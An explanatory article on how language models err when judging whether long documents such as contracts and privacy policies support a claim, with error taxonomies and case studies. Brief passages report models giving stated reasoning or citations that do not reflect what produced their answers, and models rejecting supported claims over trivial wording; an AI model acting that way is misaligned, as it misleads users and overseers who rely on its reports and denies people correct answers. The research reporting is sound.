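# How large language models misjudge whether a long document supports a claim

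## What it means for a document to support a claim

People often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge whether a document supports a statement. The statement is called the claim (or the hypothesis, in research papers), and the model's answer is its verdict. For example, a tenant might ask whether a lease allows a dog, or a lawyer might ask which of four hundred supplier contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice.

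Contract review and privacy audits are two uses for models that judge whether a document supports a claim. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), for example, uses both human and language-model analyses of online shops' compliance with a data protection law. Models also check the output of other models. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, includes an automatic verifier that judges whether a report's sources support its claims, and *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a similar check on citations in scientific papers. Developers who write rules for an AI system's behavior can also have a model grade the system's replies against them. The rulebook is then the document, and "the rules permit this reply" is the claim. In most of these settings, nobody rereads the document after the model has judged it, so a wrong verdict tends to go uncaught.

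### What a reader would infer

Computational linguists call the relation between a text and a claim it supports textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini built a public competition around it, backed by the PASCAL research network, and described the task in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Systems received pairs of short texts and had to decide whether the second followed from the first. The organisers said a text entails a claim if one can infer the claim's meaning from the text's meaning, "as would typically be interpreted by people". The guidelines for the Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) give the wording that became standard: a text entails a claim if, typically, a human reading the text would infer that the claim is most likely true.

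Logicians have a stricter relation. A text strictly implies a claim when it is impossible for the text to be true and the claim false. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give a pair of sentences on which the two notions come apart:

- Text: Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived.
- Claim: Some of the passengers died in the crash.

A text saying that most of the passengers survived does not strictly imply that some died, because it would still be true if all of them had survived. But a normal reader does infer that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. A text can also strictly imply a claim that an ordinary reader could not infer from it. For example, the axioms of arithmetic strictly imply a theorem that takes a hundred steps to prove.

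The PASCAL annotators accepted inferences that were very probable without being certain. One of their texts mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and they marked the claim that he died in 1993 as supported, although he could in theory have survived until 1994. Korman and colleagues agree with verdicts like that one but think "most likely true" is the wrong test. In their counterexample, a text says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. John very likely lost, but the text leaves open who won. They would ask instead whether a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the claim outright. This test also covers inferences that a reader would accept but would never think to draw.

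They add that whether one text entails another depends on the reader. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green" for chemists but for hardly anyone else. For contracts and policies, it makes sense to assume a competent reader of that kind of document. The document then entails, or supports, a claim when such a reader would conclude from it that the claim is true.

Under the Text Analysis Conference guidelines, readers can use background knowledge to judge whether a document supports a claim, but that knowledge cannot establish the claim by itself. For example, a reader can use the fact that Paris is in France to infer "there are Algerians in France" from "there are Algerians in Paris". But a privacy policy does not support "Paris is in France", even though that is true. A report that contains errors still supports whatever a competent reader would conclude from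 it, even if the conclusion is false.

### Three verdicts and two errors

The first competitions asked for a yes or a no. A "no" of that sort covers two quite different situations, as Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, pointed out, and Stanford NLP's *RTE3 pilot*, an optional extra round of the 2007 competition, asked for three verdicts instead:

- *Supported*: a reader would conclude from the document that the claim is true.
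- *Contradicted*: a reader would conclude that the document and the claim cannot both be true.
- *Not settled*: neither of these holds.

A contract that forbids subcontracting contradicts the claim that the supplier may hand the work to a subcontractor, and a supplier who does so is in breach. If the contract doesn't mention subcontracting, it leaves the claim unsettled. General law then applies, and a careful buyer may want to add a clause before signing. A buyer who is told only that the contract doesn't support the claim can't tell whether it forbids subcontracting or doesn't mention it.

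It can be hard to tell whether a document contradicts a claim or leaves it unsettled, because two texts conflict only if they concern the same thing. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) cites a pair of sentences from a standard dataset. In one, a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and in the other, a man drives down a lonely road. All five annotators called the pair a contradiction because they assumed, as annotators for such datasets usually do, that both sentences described the same scene. Without that assumption, the sentences most likely describe two unrelated events.

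Many applications still need a yes-or-no verdict, so they combine "contradicted" and "not settled" into "not supported". A model can then make a *false rejection*, by judging a claim "not supported" when the document supports it, or a *false acceptance*, by judging a claim "supported" when the document does not support it. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false rejection may lead a lawyer to spend an afternoon negotiating for a right the client already has, while a false acceptance may lead the client to act on a right that does not exist.

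An accuracy score doesn't distinguish false rejections from false acceptances. Voorhees tabulated 9,600 verdicts from entries in the 2007 round, and 61% were correct when reduced to yes or no. The systems falsely rejected half of all supported claims and falsely accepted 27% of the others. This imbalance matters more here than the rates themselves, which are no guide to how current models perform. The balance depends partly on strictness, meaning how much explicit support a judge requires before accepting a claim. Greater strictness generally reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

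Counting either error requires a reference label for the right verdict, which in practice is the answer human annotators gave. Annotators do not always agree, so researchers report how much they agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. It is the share of cases on which two annotators agree minus the share on which they would agree by chance, divided by one minus that chance share. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The PASCAL annotators agreed on about 80% of their pairs. With yes and no evenly split, they would have agreed on 50% by chance, so kappa was (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

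### What changes when the document is long

In the 2005 competition, the text was typically one sentence. Yin, Radev and Xiong complained in *DocNLI* (2021) that most research had stayed at that scale, and they assembled a large dataset in which the text is always a document. Documents used in practice are longer still. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and notes that regulatory filings can exceed 100,000.

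In a long document, the support for a claim may be spread across several passages. Suppose the claim is that a customer may share some software with its German subsidiary. Clause 8 of the contract permits use by "Affiliates". Clause 1 defines an Affiliate as any company in which the customer holds more than half the shares, and a schedule at the back lists the German company at 60%. Only the three passages together support the claim.

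A second difficulty is that later text can undo earlier text. Entailment in the reader's sense differs here from strict logic, where adding premises can never cancel a conclusion that the existing premises imply. Korman and colleagues illustrate this with the children's book *The Giving Tree*. A passage ending "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, until one reads the next line, "But not really." Contracts do this constantly. For example, clause 4 might let either party terminate on thirty days' notice, while clause 19 suspends clause 4 for the first year. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) collected non-disclosure agreements in which an exception sometimes sits pages away from the rule it reverses. So a reader who finds a passage that seems to prove the claim must also check that nothing elsewhere reverses it. This check takes almost no effort for a short text but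 is most of the work for a regulatory filing.

Claims about long documents also tend to be more detailed, which makes them harder to support under the traditional rule. The 2005 guidelines required the text to entail the whole claim, so the answer was "no" if there was even one part a reader could not infer. For example, a policy that promises notice within 72 hours but doesn't mention email does not support the claim "the company will notify users of a data breach by email within 72 hours". A policy that promises no notice at all gets the same "no", though most people asking would regard the two policies as very different.

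### Naming the aspect in question

One response is to tell the judge which part of the claim matters. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a task in which the judge receives two texts and a question, and decides whether the first text entails the second *with respect to the question*. In the paper's example, one text has Jack working in the park and the other has him sleeping in the park. The texts contradict each other as a whole, but the first entails the second with respect to the question "Where is Jack?", because both place him in the park.

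For longer texts, they paired Wikipedia biographies with biographies of the same people written by language models, and turned the individual facts into questions, an average of 28 per pair. The model-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty had the right profession but the wrong date of birth, so no single verdict on the pair makes sense, and the right verdict is yes for the question about his profession and no for the one about his birth.

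They then ran five models from OpenAI and Google, the newest of them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with and without the question. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported cases and accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores about 0.5. On the biographies, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 0.80 with the question and 0.59 without it. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a judge who never sees the question has to give the same answer for all 28 facts, and even the best such set of answers would score only 0.75. On another dataset, where each text took a yes or no position on one issue, removing the question lowered the score much less, from 0.65 to 0.58, presumably because the texts made the issue plain. The labels are also noisy. A hand check of 51 biography items found that 84% were labeled correctly.

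The models are old now and their exact scores matter little, but the lesson about the task seems solid. Whether a document "supports" a claim with several parts can be unclear until we know what the person asking wants to find out. Suppose an auditor asks whether "Acme's 2021 policy lets it share location data with advertisers", but the policy dates from 2022. The year is probably a slip, unless the auditor is reconstructing what users agreed to in 2021, in which case it is essential. A model given the claim but not the auditor's purpose has to guess which is true.

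### The whole document or a few passages

There are two main ways to ask a model whether a document supports a claim. The direct way is to paste the entire document into the prompt, followed by the claim and a request for a verdict. The model then has everything relevant, but it still has to find the relevant parts and combine them. Reading that much text for every claim is also slow and expensive, and Liu and colleagues raise this objection for services that must answer while a user waits.

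The alternative is retrieval: a search step picks out a few passages and the model sees only those. In the version that *DeepSciVerify* describes, software cuts the text into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly encodes its meaning. It does the same to the claim. It then scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

similarity = (**v**_claim · **v**_chunk) / (‖**v**_claim‖ ‖**v**_chunk‖),

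and passes the top few on to the model. *DEER* uses chunks of about 1,000 tokens and keeps the best two, on the grounds that long inputs cost more and that irrelevant text can itself lead the verifier astray. Keeping four chunks instead of two raised accuracy in one configuration from 77.0% to 79.3%, and raised the cost by about 35%. The designers stayed with two.

A passage's similarity to a claim is a poor guide to whether it bears on the claim. The clause that suspends clause 4, for example, may never use the word "terminate". *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) warns that filtering can remove crucial evidence. The organisers of the 2011 competition had measured such a loss with a plain keyword search. Even when they kept the hundred best-ranked sentences for each claim, about 20% of the sentences that entailed it were missing.

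A passage taken out of its document can also lose the context needed to judge a claim. Chen and colleagues checked the claim that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001 against a retrieved sentence in which "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. The sentence contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant otherwise, but nothing in it shows who "he" is. An older model classified the sentence as a contradiction. Across 1,143 claim-and-sentence pairs, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was right only 37% of the time when it judged that a sentence contradicted a claim. The researchers deliberately chose hard pairs, drawing them from cases where the older model found a relation between a claim and a page that was probably about something else.

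To save compute, systems sometimes skip the search and read only as much of the document as fits within their input limit. Liu and colleagues tested small verifiers on documents averaging about 17,500 tokens. They arranged for half the accompanying answers to contain invented material. A verifier limited to 8,000 tokens caught 6% of the inventions, while one that could read 32,000 caught 55%. Each missed invention was a false acceptance. Missing text can just as easily cause a false rejection, when it includes the clause that would have proved the claim.

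## Three kinds of error and how to tell them apart

It is more useful to sort wrong verdicts by cause than by whether they are false rejections or false acceptances, because a developer needs to know the cause to fix the error. Clearer instructions to the model won't help if the search step never supplied the deciding clause, and a better search won't help if the model had the clause but didn't accept a synonym. The three recurring causes are an overly literal reading, a missed cue and an invalid inference.

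### One contract, three errors

Suppose the terms of a messaging service run to sixty pages and include these provisions:

- Clause 2: "Only persons aged 18 or over may hold an account."
- Clause 9: "The company shall not disclose user content to any third party, except as set out in Schedule B."
- Schedule B, on page 57: "The company may share messages with fraud-prevention contractors."

Someone asks a model to check three claims against these terms, and it gets all three wrong.

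The model rejects the claim "The service is for adults only" on the grounds that clause 2 restricts who may hold an account and never describes the service as for adults. This is an *overly literal reading*, in which the model rejects a claim because its wording differs from the document's in a way that would not matter to a competent reader. Nobody can send a message without an account, so restricting who may hold an account also restricts who may use the service. The objection would be valid if visitors could read public posts without an account.

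The model accepts the claim "Messages never leave the company" and cites the ban in clause 9 without considering Schedule B. This is a *missed cue*, an error caused by failing to consider a definition, exception, cross-reference or other passage that bears on the claim. The term applies whether the model overlooked Schedule B in its prompt or the search step failed to supply it, though the remedies differ.

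The model also accepts "The company shares messages with contractors", and this time it quotes Schedule B correctly. But "may" only gives the company permission to share messages, and it might never have done so. This is an *invalid inference*, which means the model took the relevant passages into account but drew a conclusion that does not follow from them. The right verdict is "not settled". Strictly, the same verdict applies to the claim that messages never leave the company. But if the person asking wants to know what the company has promised, Schedule B contradicts that claim.

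An overly literal reading always produces a false rejection. The other two errors can produce either false rejections or false acceptances. A model that misses an exception will tend to accept claims it should reject, but one that misses a definition may reject a claim that the definition would have proved. A model that miscounts a notice period can reject a true claim about the last day for giving notice.

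The categories overlap somewhat, since rejecting the adults-only claim also means drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from the text. That error has its own category because changing the judge's strictness affects it differently. A judge told to be less strict would probably accept the adults-only claim, but it would also be more likely to read "may share" as "shares".

Exceptions cause trouble at the border between missed cues and invalid inferences. *LEGO* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, has a category called "exception bypass", with 30 errors, about 7% of its total. In these cases the model finds the right general rule but fails to test whether an exception defeats it. That is a missed cue if the exception played no part in the judgement. If the model considered Schedule B and wrongly decided that messages are not "user content", it made an invalid inference. (Other researchers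 draw a similar line between premise-level and conclusion-level errors.)

### Three tests

It is hard to observe what went into a model's judgement, but easy to change the input and see what happens to the verdict.

One test is to rerun the model with only the decisive passages, clause 9 and Schedule B. If it now rejects "Messages never leave the company", the original error was probably a missed cue. The other two errors should persist, because they occur even when the model has found the right passages.

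One test is to reword the claim in the document's terms, for example by replacing "The service is for adults only" with "Only people aged 18 or over may hold an account". If the model now accepts the claim, the original wording was the obstacle, provided the passages in the prompt stayed the same. In a system with retrieval, they can change, because a claim in the document's own words is easier to match to the right chunk. Rewording can then fix a missed cue and make it look like a quibble over wording.

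One test is to ask the model which passages it relied on and how it got from them to its verdict, then check each step. On the contractor claim, the model might reply that Schedule B permits sharing with contractors and that the company therefore shares messages with them. That doesn't follow, because permission to share messages doesn't establish that the company shares them. This test checks for invalid inferences directly, whereas the other two can only suggest one by ruling out the other kinds of error.

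### Where the tests fail

To test a model on the decisive passages alone, someone has to know which passages those are, and that usually means already knowing the right verdict. The test can't be done when a contract doesn't mention a point, because only the whole document can show that the point is missing.

Shortening the prompt also changes more than one thing. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed filler between a problem's evidence and its question, and checked separately whether the model could recite both word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited both for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%. Even blank space could hurt performance. In one example, a model was given x1 = 100 and x2 = x1, followed by 25,000 spaces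 and a question. It correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

If a model makes an error on the full document but not on the decisive passages alone, the error may have come from length rather than a missed cue. One possible control is to pad those passages with irrelevant text up to the original length. If the error comes back, length is the more likely cause. The effect of length depends on the model and the task. Adding 30,000 spaces lowered GPT-4o's score by 7 points on school mathematics problems but did not lower it on adding up variables.

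The rewording test has a more formal relative. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected several paraphrases of each of 1,000 reasoning problems. They measured how often a model was right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, this consistency is

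P_C = average over problems of [θ² + (1 − θ)²].

Two models can each be 80% accurate but differ in consistency, the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. If a model gets every paraphrase right for 80% of the problems and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, its consistency is 1 and its errors have nothing to do with wording. If it instead gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every problem, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and wording can explain all of its errors. RoBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era, had 84.6% accuracy and 90.1% consistency on one group of problems, which implies that phrasing accounted for about 38% of the variance in whether it was right.

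Rewording a claim to test for overly literal reading can change what the claim means, so a change of verdict counts as evidence only if a competent reader would treat the two wordings as the same claim. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase by hand. They had considered using entailment models instead but found them too strict, which makes the test harder to automate.

Checking a model's stated reasons has limited value because they may not be what produced its verdict. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Across twelve open-weight reasoning models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their answers, so a user who sees only the final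 explanation is less likely to see the hint acknowledged.

Citations have the same weakness. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) took four words from a model's answer, pasted them into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the altered passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web. The model had only 7 billion parameters, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), who devised the method, had reported in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that up to 57% of citations did not reflect real use of the source. A model could therefore cite Schedule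 B without having used it, and a missed cue would then look like an invalid inference.

Sometimes the model's stated reasoning is sound and the error comes afterwards. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model had the sentence that refutes the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage backed it.

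In one set of runs, the system returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence was sufficient to settle. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and validation rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. Anyone diagnosing an error should first check that the reported verdict is the one the model reached. In the same study, identical requests sometimes received different verdicts, so each test needs several runs.

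### PolicyLR's 280 errors

In *PolicyLR*, Hooda, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort real errors by cause. Their system uses a language model to judge whether a privacy policy supports each of a set of statements, producing a table of statements marked true or false that software can query.

To test it, they used ToS;DR ("Terms of Service; Didn't Read"), a website where volunteers link passages of policies to short statements such as "You can delete your content from this service" and moderators approve the links. The approved statements served as true claims, each with its supporting passage. For false claims, they found 11 pairs of statements that cannot both be true. When moderators had approved one statement in a pair for a policy, the other became a false claim about that policy. The test had 1,300 true claims and 1,222 false ones. (The paper also mentions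 totals of 2,656 and 1,522, which are inconsistent with these counts and with each other.) A search step picked the five or ten 300-token segments (approximate length) of the policy most similar to the claim, and the model answered yes or no.

With ten segments, GPT-4o made 204 false rejections and 76 false acceptances, or 15.7% of the true claims and 6.2% of the false ones. In 95 of the 204 false rejections, the search had not retrieved the volunteers' excerpt. The paper reports elsewhere that the search did retrieve it for 1,056 of the true claims, which makes it possible to work out the error rate with and without it:

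| Volunteers' excerpt | True claims | False rejections | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 1,056 | 109 | 10.3% |
| Not retrieved | 244 | 95 | 38.9% |

The error rate was almost four times as high without the excerpt. If GPT-4o had rejected those 244 claims at the 10.3% rate, it would still have made about 25 of the 95 errors, so the search accounts for roughly 70. This assumes that the two groups of claims were otherwise equally hard, which may not be true.

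A correct verdict doesn't prove that the model had the decisive passages. GPT-4o was right on 149 of the 244 claims without the excerpt. Privacy policies repeat the same points, so another retrieved passage may have supported the claim just as well. The model may also have guessed from what such policies usually contain. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the supplied text was not enough to settle the answer.

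Showing GPT-4o ten segments instead of five raised its recall, the share of true claims it accepted, from 0.76 to 0.84, which is about 100 fewer false rejections. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94. The recall of Llama 3 8B, the smallest model in the test, rose more, from 0.76 to 0.91, but its precision fell from 0.86 to 0.81. Judging from these scores, the extra text increased its false acceptances from roughly 160 to 280.

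In the other 109 false rejections, the prompt included the excerpt. Hooda and colleagues give examples of these but don't count how many were of each type. In one, the claim was that the service is only available to users over a certain age. GPT-4o noted that the company could terminate access if it believed a user was underage, but rejected the claim because the policy set no specific age limit, which the claim did not require. The researchers call this reasoning "too nit-picky", and it is a clear example of an overly literal reading.

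In another example, the claim was that the service's cookies contain no personally identifying information. GPT-4o rejected it because the policy said this about performance cookies but not about security or strictly necessary ones. This time the researchers reread the policy and concluded that the model was right and the reference label was wrong. In both examples, the model rejected the claim because it went slightly further than the policy. Counting the hedges or quibbles in a model's explanations can't distinguish the two rejections, because that requires judging whether the gap matters.

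GPT-4o's citations were a fairly reliable guide to the evidence. It cited about two of the ten segments per answer, and these included the volunteers' excerpt in 854 (81%) of the 1,056 cases where the excerpt was available.

The researchers also used Llama 3 70B to check 419 policies against rules drawn from European data protection law, and found an invalid inference. The claim was that users of alibaba.com can delete their account, although the company may keep some data. The model concluded that users could request deletion because the policy said the company would delete or anonymize data it no longer needed. But a company can delete data on its own schedule without giving users the right to request deletion.

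For the rule that users should be able to modify or delete their data, a stricter test of compliance raised precision but lowered recall. When the system counted a policy as compliant if it offered any one of editing, deactivation and deletion, precision was 0.86 and recall 0.98 on one of the two datasets. When it required all three, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.42.

A more recent study, *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), also found false rejections that a failed search can't explain. It tested models on claims about scientific manuscripts, including 500 taken from the manuscripts themselves, which the manuscripts should therefore support. With the whole manuscript in the prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 86.6% of these 500 claims. On the rest, unless the claim misstated the manuscript, the model had the evidence but overlooked it, quibbled or reasoned badly.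 When o4-mini saw only a few retrieved passages, it was right on 81.8% to 90.4%, depending on the search method.

### Other ways of sorting errors

The simplest alternative has two categories. *UniDoc* (2025) attributes an error to retrieval if any page of the reference evidence is missing, and to reasoning otherwise. Software can apply this rule without human judgement, but the rule doesn't separate quibbles from invalid inferences. It also attributes errors to retrieval that the model would have made even with the missing pages.

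*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorts the errors of a very small verifier into five main categories. One of them, "overcautiousness", resembles overly literal reading but also includes rejecting a claim when most of its parts have support. Some of those rejections are correct under the traditional rule that a document must support the whole claim. "Lexical overlap bias" is the opposite of quibbling, because the model accepts a claim that shares words with the document on the basis of those words.

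Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, developed a more detailed scheme for Vietnamese law. Four models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, explained 60 articles of the penal code, civil code and land law in plain language, with a practical example for each. They did this twice, producing 480 explanations. Law students sorted the errors into nine categories, with a kappa of 0.72 before they settled their disagreements. Adding up the counts for the four models gives 594 errors:

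| Category | Errors | Nearest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of core elements | 80 | Missed cue |
| Omission of exceptions | 85 | Missed cue |
| Cross-reference failure | 0 | Missed cue |
| Misinterpretation of a legal term | 98 | Invalid inference |
| Incorrect example | 110 | Invalid inference |
| Hallucination | 71 | None |
| Oversimplification | 73 | None |
| Internal contradiction | 20 | None |
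| Irrelevant example | 57 | None |

More than a third of the errors fall outside the three kinds, mostly because the task was different. Writing an explanation allows more kinds of error than answering yes or no, such as inventing a penalty or choosing a useless example. No category corresponds to overly literal reading, because the models had no claims to reject. The categories that do correspond to one of the three kinds match it only loosely. For example, a model might deliberately leave an exception out of a plain-language summary to keep it short. The models also received one article at a time, so the absence of cross-reference failures doesn't show that they would avoid such failures in long contracts.

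*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classified wrong answers to Chinese university exam questions. Gaps in subject knowledge accounted for 47.7% of them and "misunderstanding" for 39.8%. Misunderstanding includes both misreading the question and overlooking a decisive cue, so the 39.8% can't be used as a rate of missed cues. The paper's "logical reasoning errors" correspond to invalid inferences, but its knowledge gaps, factual inaccuracies and wrongly formatted answers don't fit any of this section's three kinds of error.

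Each wrong answer in that study received a single label. When several labels applied, the one used was the first in a fixed order: knowledge gaps, misunderstanding, reasoning. An answer with both a missed cue and bad reasoning therefore counted only as a misunderstanding, which lowers the apparent share of reasoning errors. The same can happen with a contract. A model might overlook Schedule B and then, once someone supplies it, read "may share" as "shares". Anyone who stops after the first diagnosis will record the missed cue but not the invalid inference.

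## Overly literal reading

The crudest form of overly literal reading is rejecting a claim because it doesn't repeat the document's exact words or numbers. An ordinary reader would agree that a table listing a city's population as 4,973,000 supports the claim "the city has about 5 million residents." In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3, checked claims that another model had written from statistical tables, sometimes rounding numbers to make the claims sound natural. Llama 3.3 often judged a claim false if it involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow small differences. Rounding also caused most of Qwen3's "false" verdicts.

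A judge can also fail to use ordinary background knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. Some prompts discourage using such knowledge because developers want the model to answer from the document rather than from memory. For example, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a fact-checking prompt with the instruction not to "fill gaps with memorized world knowledge", which, read literally, excludes even basic facts like the location of Paris.

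A claim with several parts gives a judge more possible reasons to reject it. Under the traditional rule, the document must support every part, so rejecting a claim over one unsupported part is often correct. Rejection is overly literal when the missing part would make no difference to a competent reader. A judge can also read into a claim something it doesn't say, as GPT-4o did when it rejected a claim about a minimum age because the policy named no specific age.

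Finally, a judge can ignore what a text plainly implies. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini read 30 short passages and list what each passage stated or implied. The models then reviewed their own inferences and discarded those they considered unsupported. People labeled the same statements as stated, deducible or wrong.

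On 15 passages about social situations, Mistral rejected 22.5% of the statements, while a majority of human readers rejected 7.0%. Most of the difference came from statements that people thought a reader could deduce. Mistral and the other model tested also tended to treat a statement as explicit only if the passage contained it nearly word for word, whereas people accepted paraphrases. When asked which of two events came first, the models answered "no clear relation" for a third of the pairs, compared with 6.7% for people.

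On 15 shorter and more factual passages, the gap almost disappeared. Mistral rejected 14.8% of its statements and people rejected 10.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were stricter than on the social passages, perhaps because a bare factual sentence gives a reader less to infer from. But students labeled the social passages and paid online workers labeled the factual ones, so the change may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

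### GPT-5 and 91 Saudi privacy policies

*Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* shows how such disagreements arise on real policies. Eman Alashwali and Abeer Alhuzali examined 100 online shops operating in Saudi Arabia, of which 91 had a privacy policy. The policies averaged just under 2,000 words, and the longest had 11,761. For each one, two researchers answered four questions, based on the Saudi data protection law. Does the policy tell customers:

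- how long the company keeps their data, or how it decides this?
- that they can request the destruction of their data?
- that they can request a copy of their data "in a readable and clear format"?
- how to file a complaint about the handling of their data?

The researchers answered each question "yes", "no" or "other", using "other" mostly for edge cases. They worked separately on nearly all the policies and then resolved their disagreements. GPT-5 later received the full text of each policy with one question at a time, the same three options, and an instruction to use only that text.

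GPT-5 matched the agreed human answer in 298 of 364 cases, or 82%. The two researchers had also agreed with each other 82% of the time before they discussed their answers. On the question about copies, though, they had agreed on 77% of policies, and GPT-5 matched their final answer on only 58%.

Alashwali and Alhuzali then looked for the reason behind each of the 66 disagreements:

| Question | Same answer | GPT-5 stricter | GPT-5 more lenient | Human error | Model error |
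|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | 87 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Destruction | 84 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy | 53 | 31 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Complaints | 74 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 298 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The researchers attribute all 40 of the stricter answers to literal interpretation. They say the 31 about copies resulted from the phrase "in a readable and clear format". The researchers had answered "yes" whenever a policy offered a copy, and noted in a comment if the phrase was missing. GPT-5 treated its absence as a reason not to answer "yes".

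The seven stricter answers about complaints are better examples of overly literal reading. The policies involved gave an email address for customers who had "any concerns" or disagreed with the terms. GPT-5 answered that a contact address for concerns was not a mechanism for complaints, but the regulator's sample wording for a complaints clause begins "If you have any concerns".

In half of the 20 lenient answers, GPT-5 drew on rights from other countries' laws. Six concerned policies that offered customers "access" to their data or the right to transfer it elsewhere. GPT-5 answered "yes" for these, while the researchers answered "other". Under European law, the right of access includes a copy of the data, but Saudi law treats access and copies separately. In four more cases, GPT-5 counted a European-style "right to object" as a complaints mechanism.

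Five lenient answers came from over-generalizing. For instance, GPT-5 took a retention period for website comments to cover all personal data, and counted a way to unsubscribe from marketing as a way to complain. In two cases, it combined a statement that the company used data to respond to complaints with general contact details elsewhere in the policy, and treated them as a complaints procedure. The last three came from a single policy that had headings but no text beneath them. GPT-5 answered "other" because the headings contained relevant words.

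Two of the four human errors went unnoticed because the relevant text was hard to find, in one case inside a policy with 26 collapsible menus. GPT-5's strict reading exposed another. A policy said that customers who disagreed with changes to it could have their details removed. The researchers missed the condition and recorded a right to destruction, but GPT-5's response noted that the policy stated no general right. The two model errors happened because the extracted text included the page's footer, whose contact details GPT-5 treated as part of the policy.

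GPT-5 treated similar policies inconsistently, so a high bar for support doesn't fully explain its answers. Four policies let customers delete their account or profile data but didn't mention other personal data. The researchers answered "other" for all four, while GPT-5 answered "no" for two and "yes" for two.

### Nit-picking or obeying?

The question about copies produced 31 of the 40 stricter answers, and it contained the very phrase that GPT-5 insisted on. The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct every answer to it:

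| Researchers' answer | GPT-5: yes | GPT-5: other | GPT-5: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (31 policies) | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Other (19 policies) | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| No (41 policies) | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The missing phrase can't fully explain all 31 cases. In 13 of them, the researchers answered "other" because the policy offered access to data but not a copy. Saudi law treats access and copies separately, so "no" is a reasonable answer to a question about copies with or without the phrase.

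That leaves 18 policies that did offer a copy. GPT-5 answered "no" for only six of these and "other" for 12, which seems a fair description of a policy that offers a copy but doesn't specify its format.

Even those six are hard to call mistakes. The phrase comes from the law, and the study's own list of legal requirements includes it. GPT-5 had instructions to rely only on the policy's text, and under the traditional rule a document has to support the whole claim. The researchers considered the same question and deliberately made an exception, but they didn't tell GPT-5 about it.

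The counterargument is that a customer who reads "you may request a copy of your data" will expect a copy they can read, and no one would normally ask for that to be spelled out. This holds for legibility, but the Saudi regulation also requires a commonly used electronic format, which a promise of a copy doesn't imply. A customer asking whether the shop will hand over their data should get a "yes", but a regulator checking the policy against the law might well want "other".

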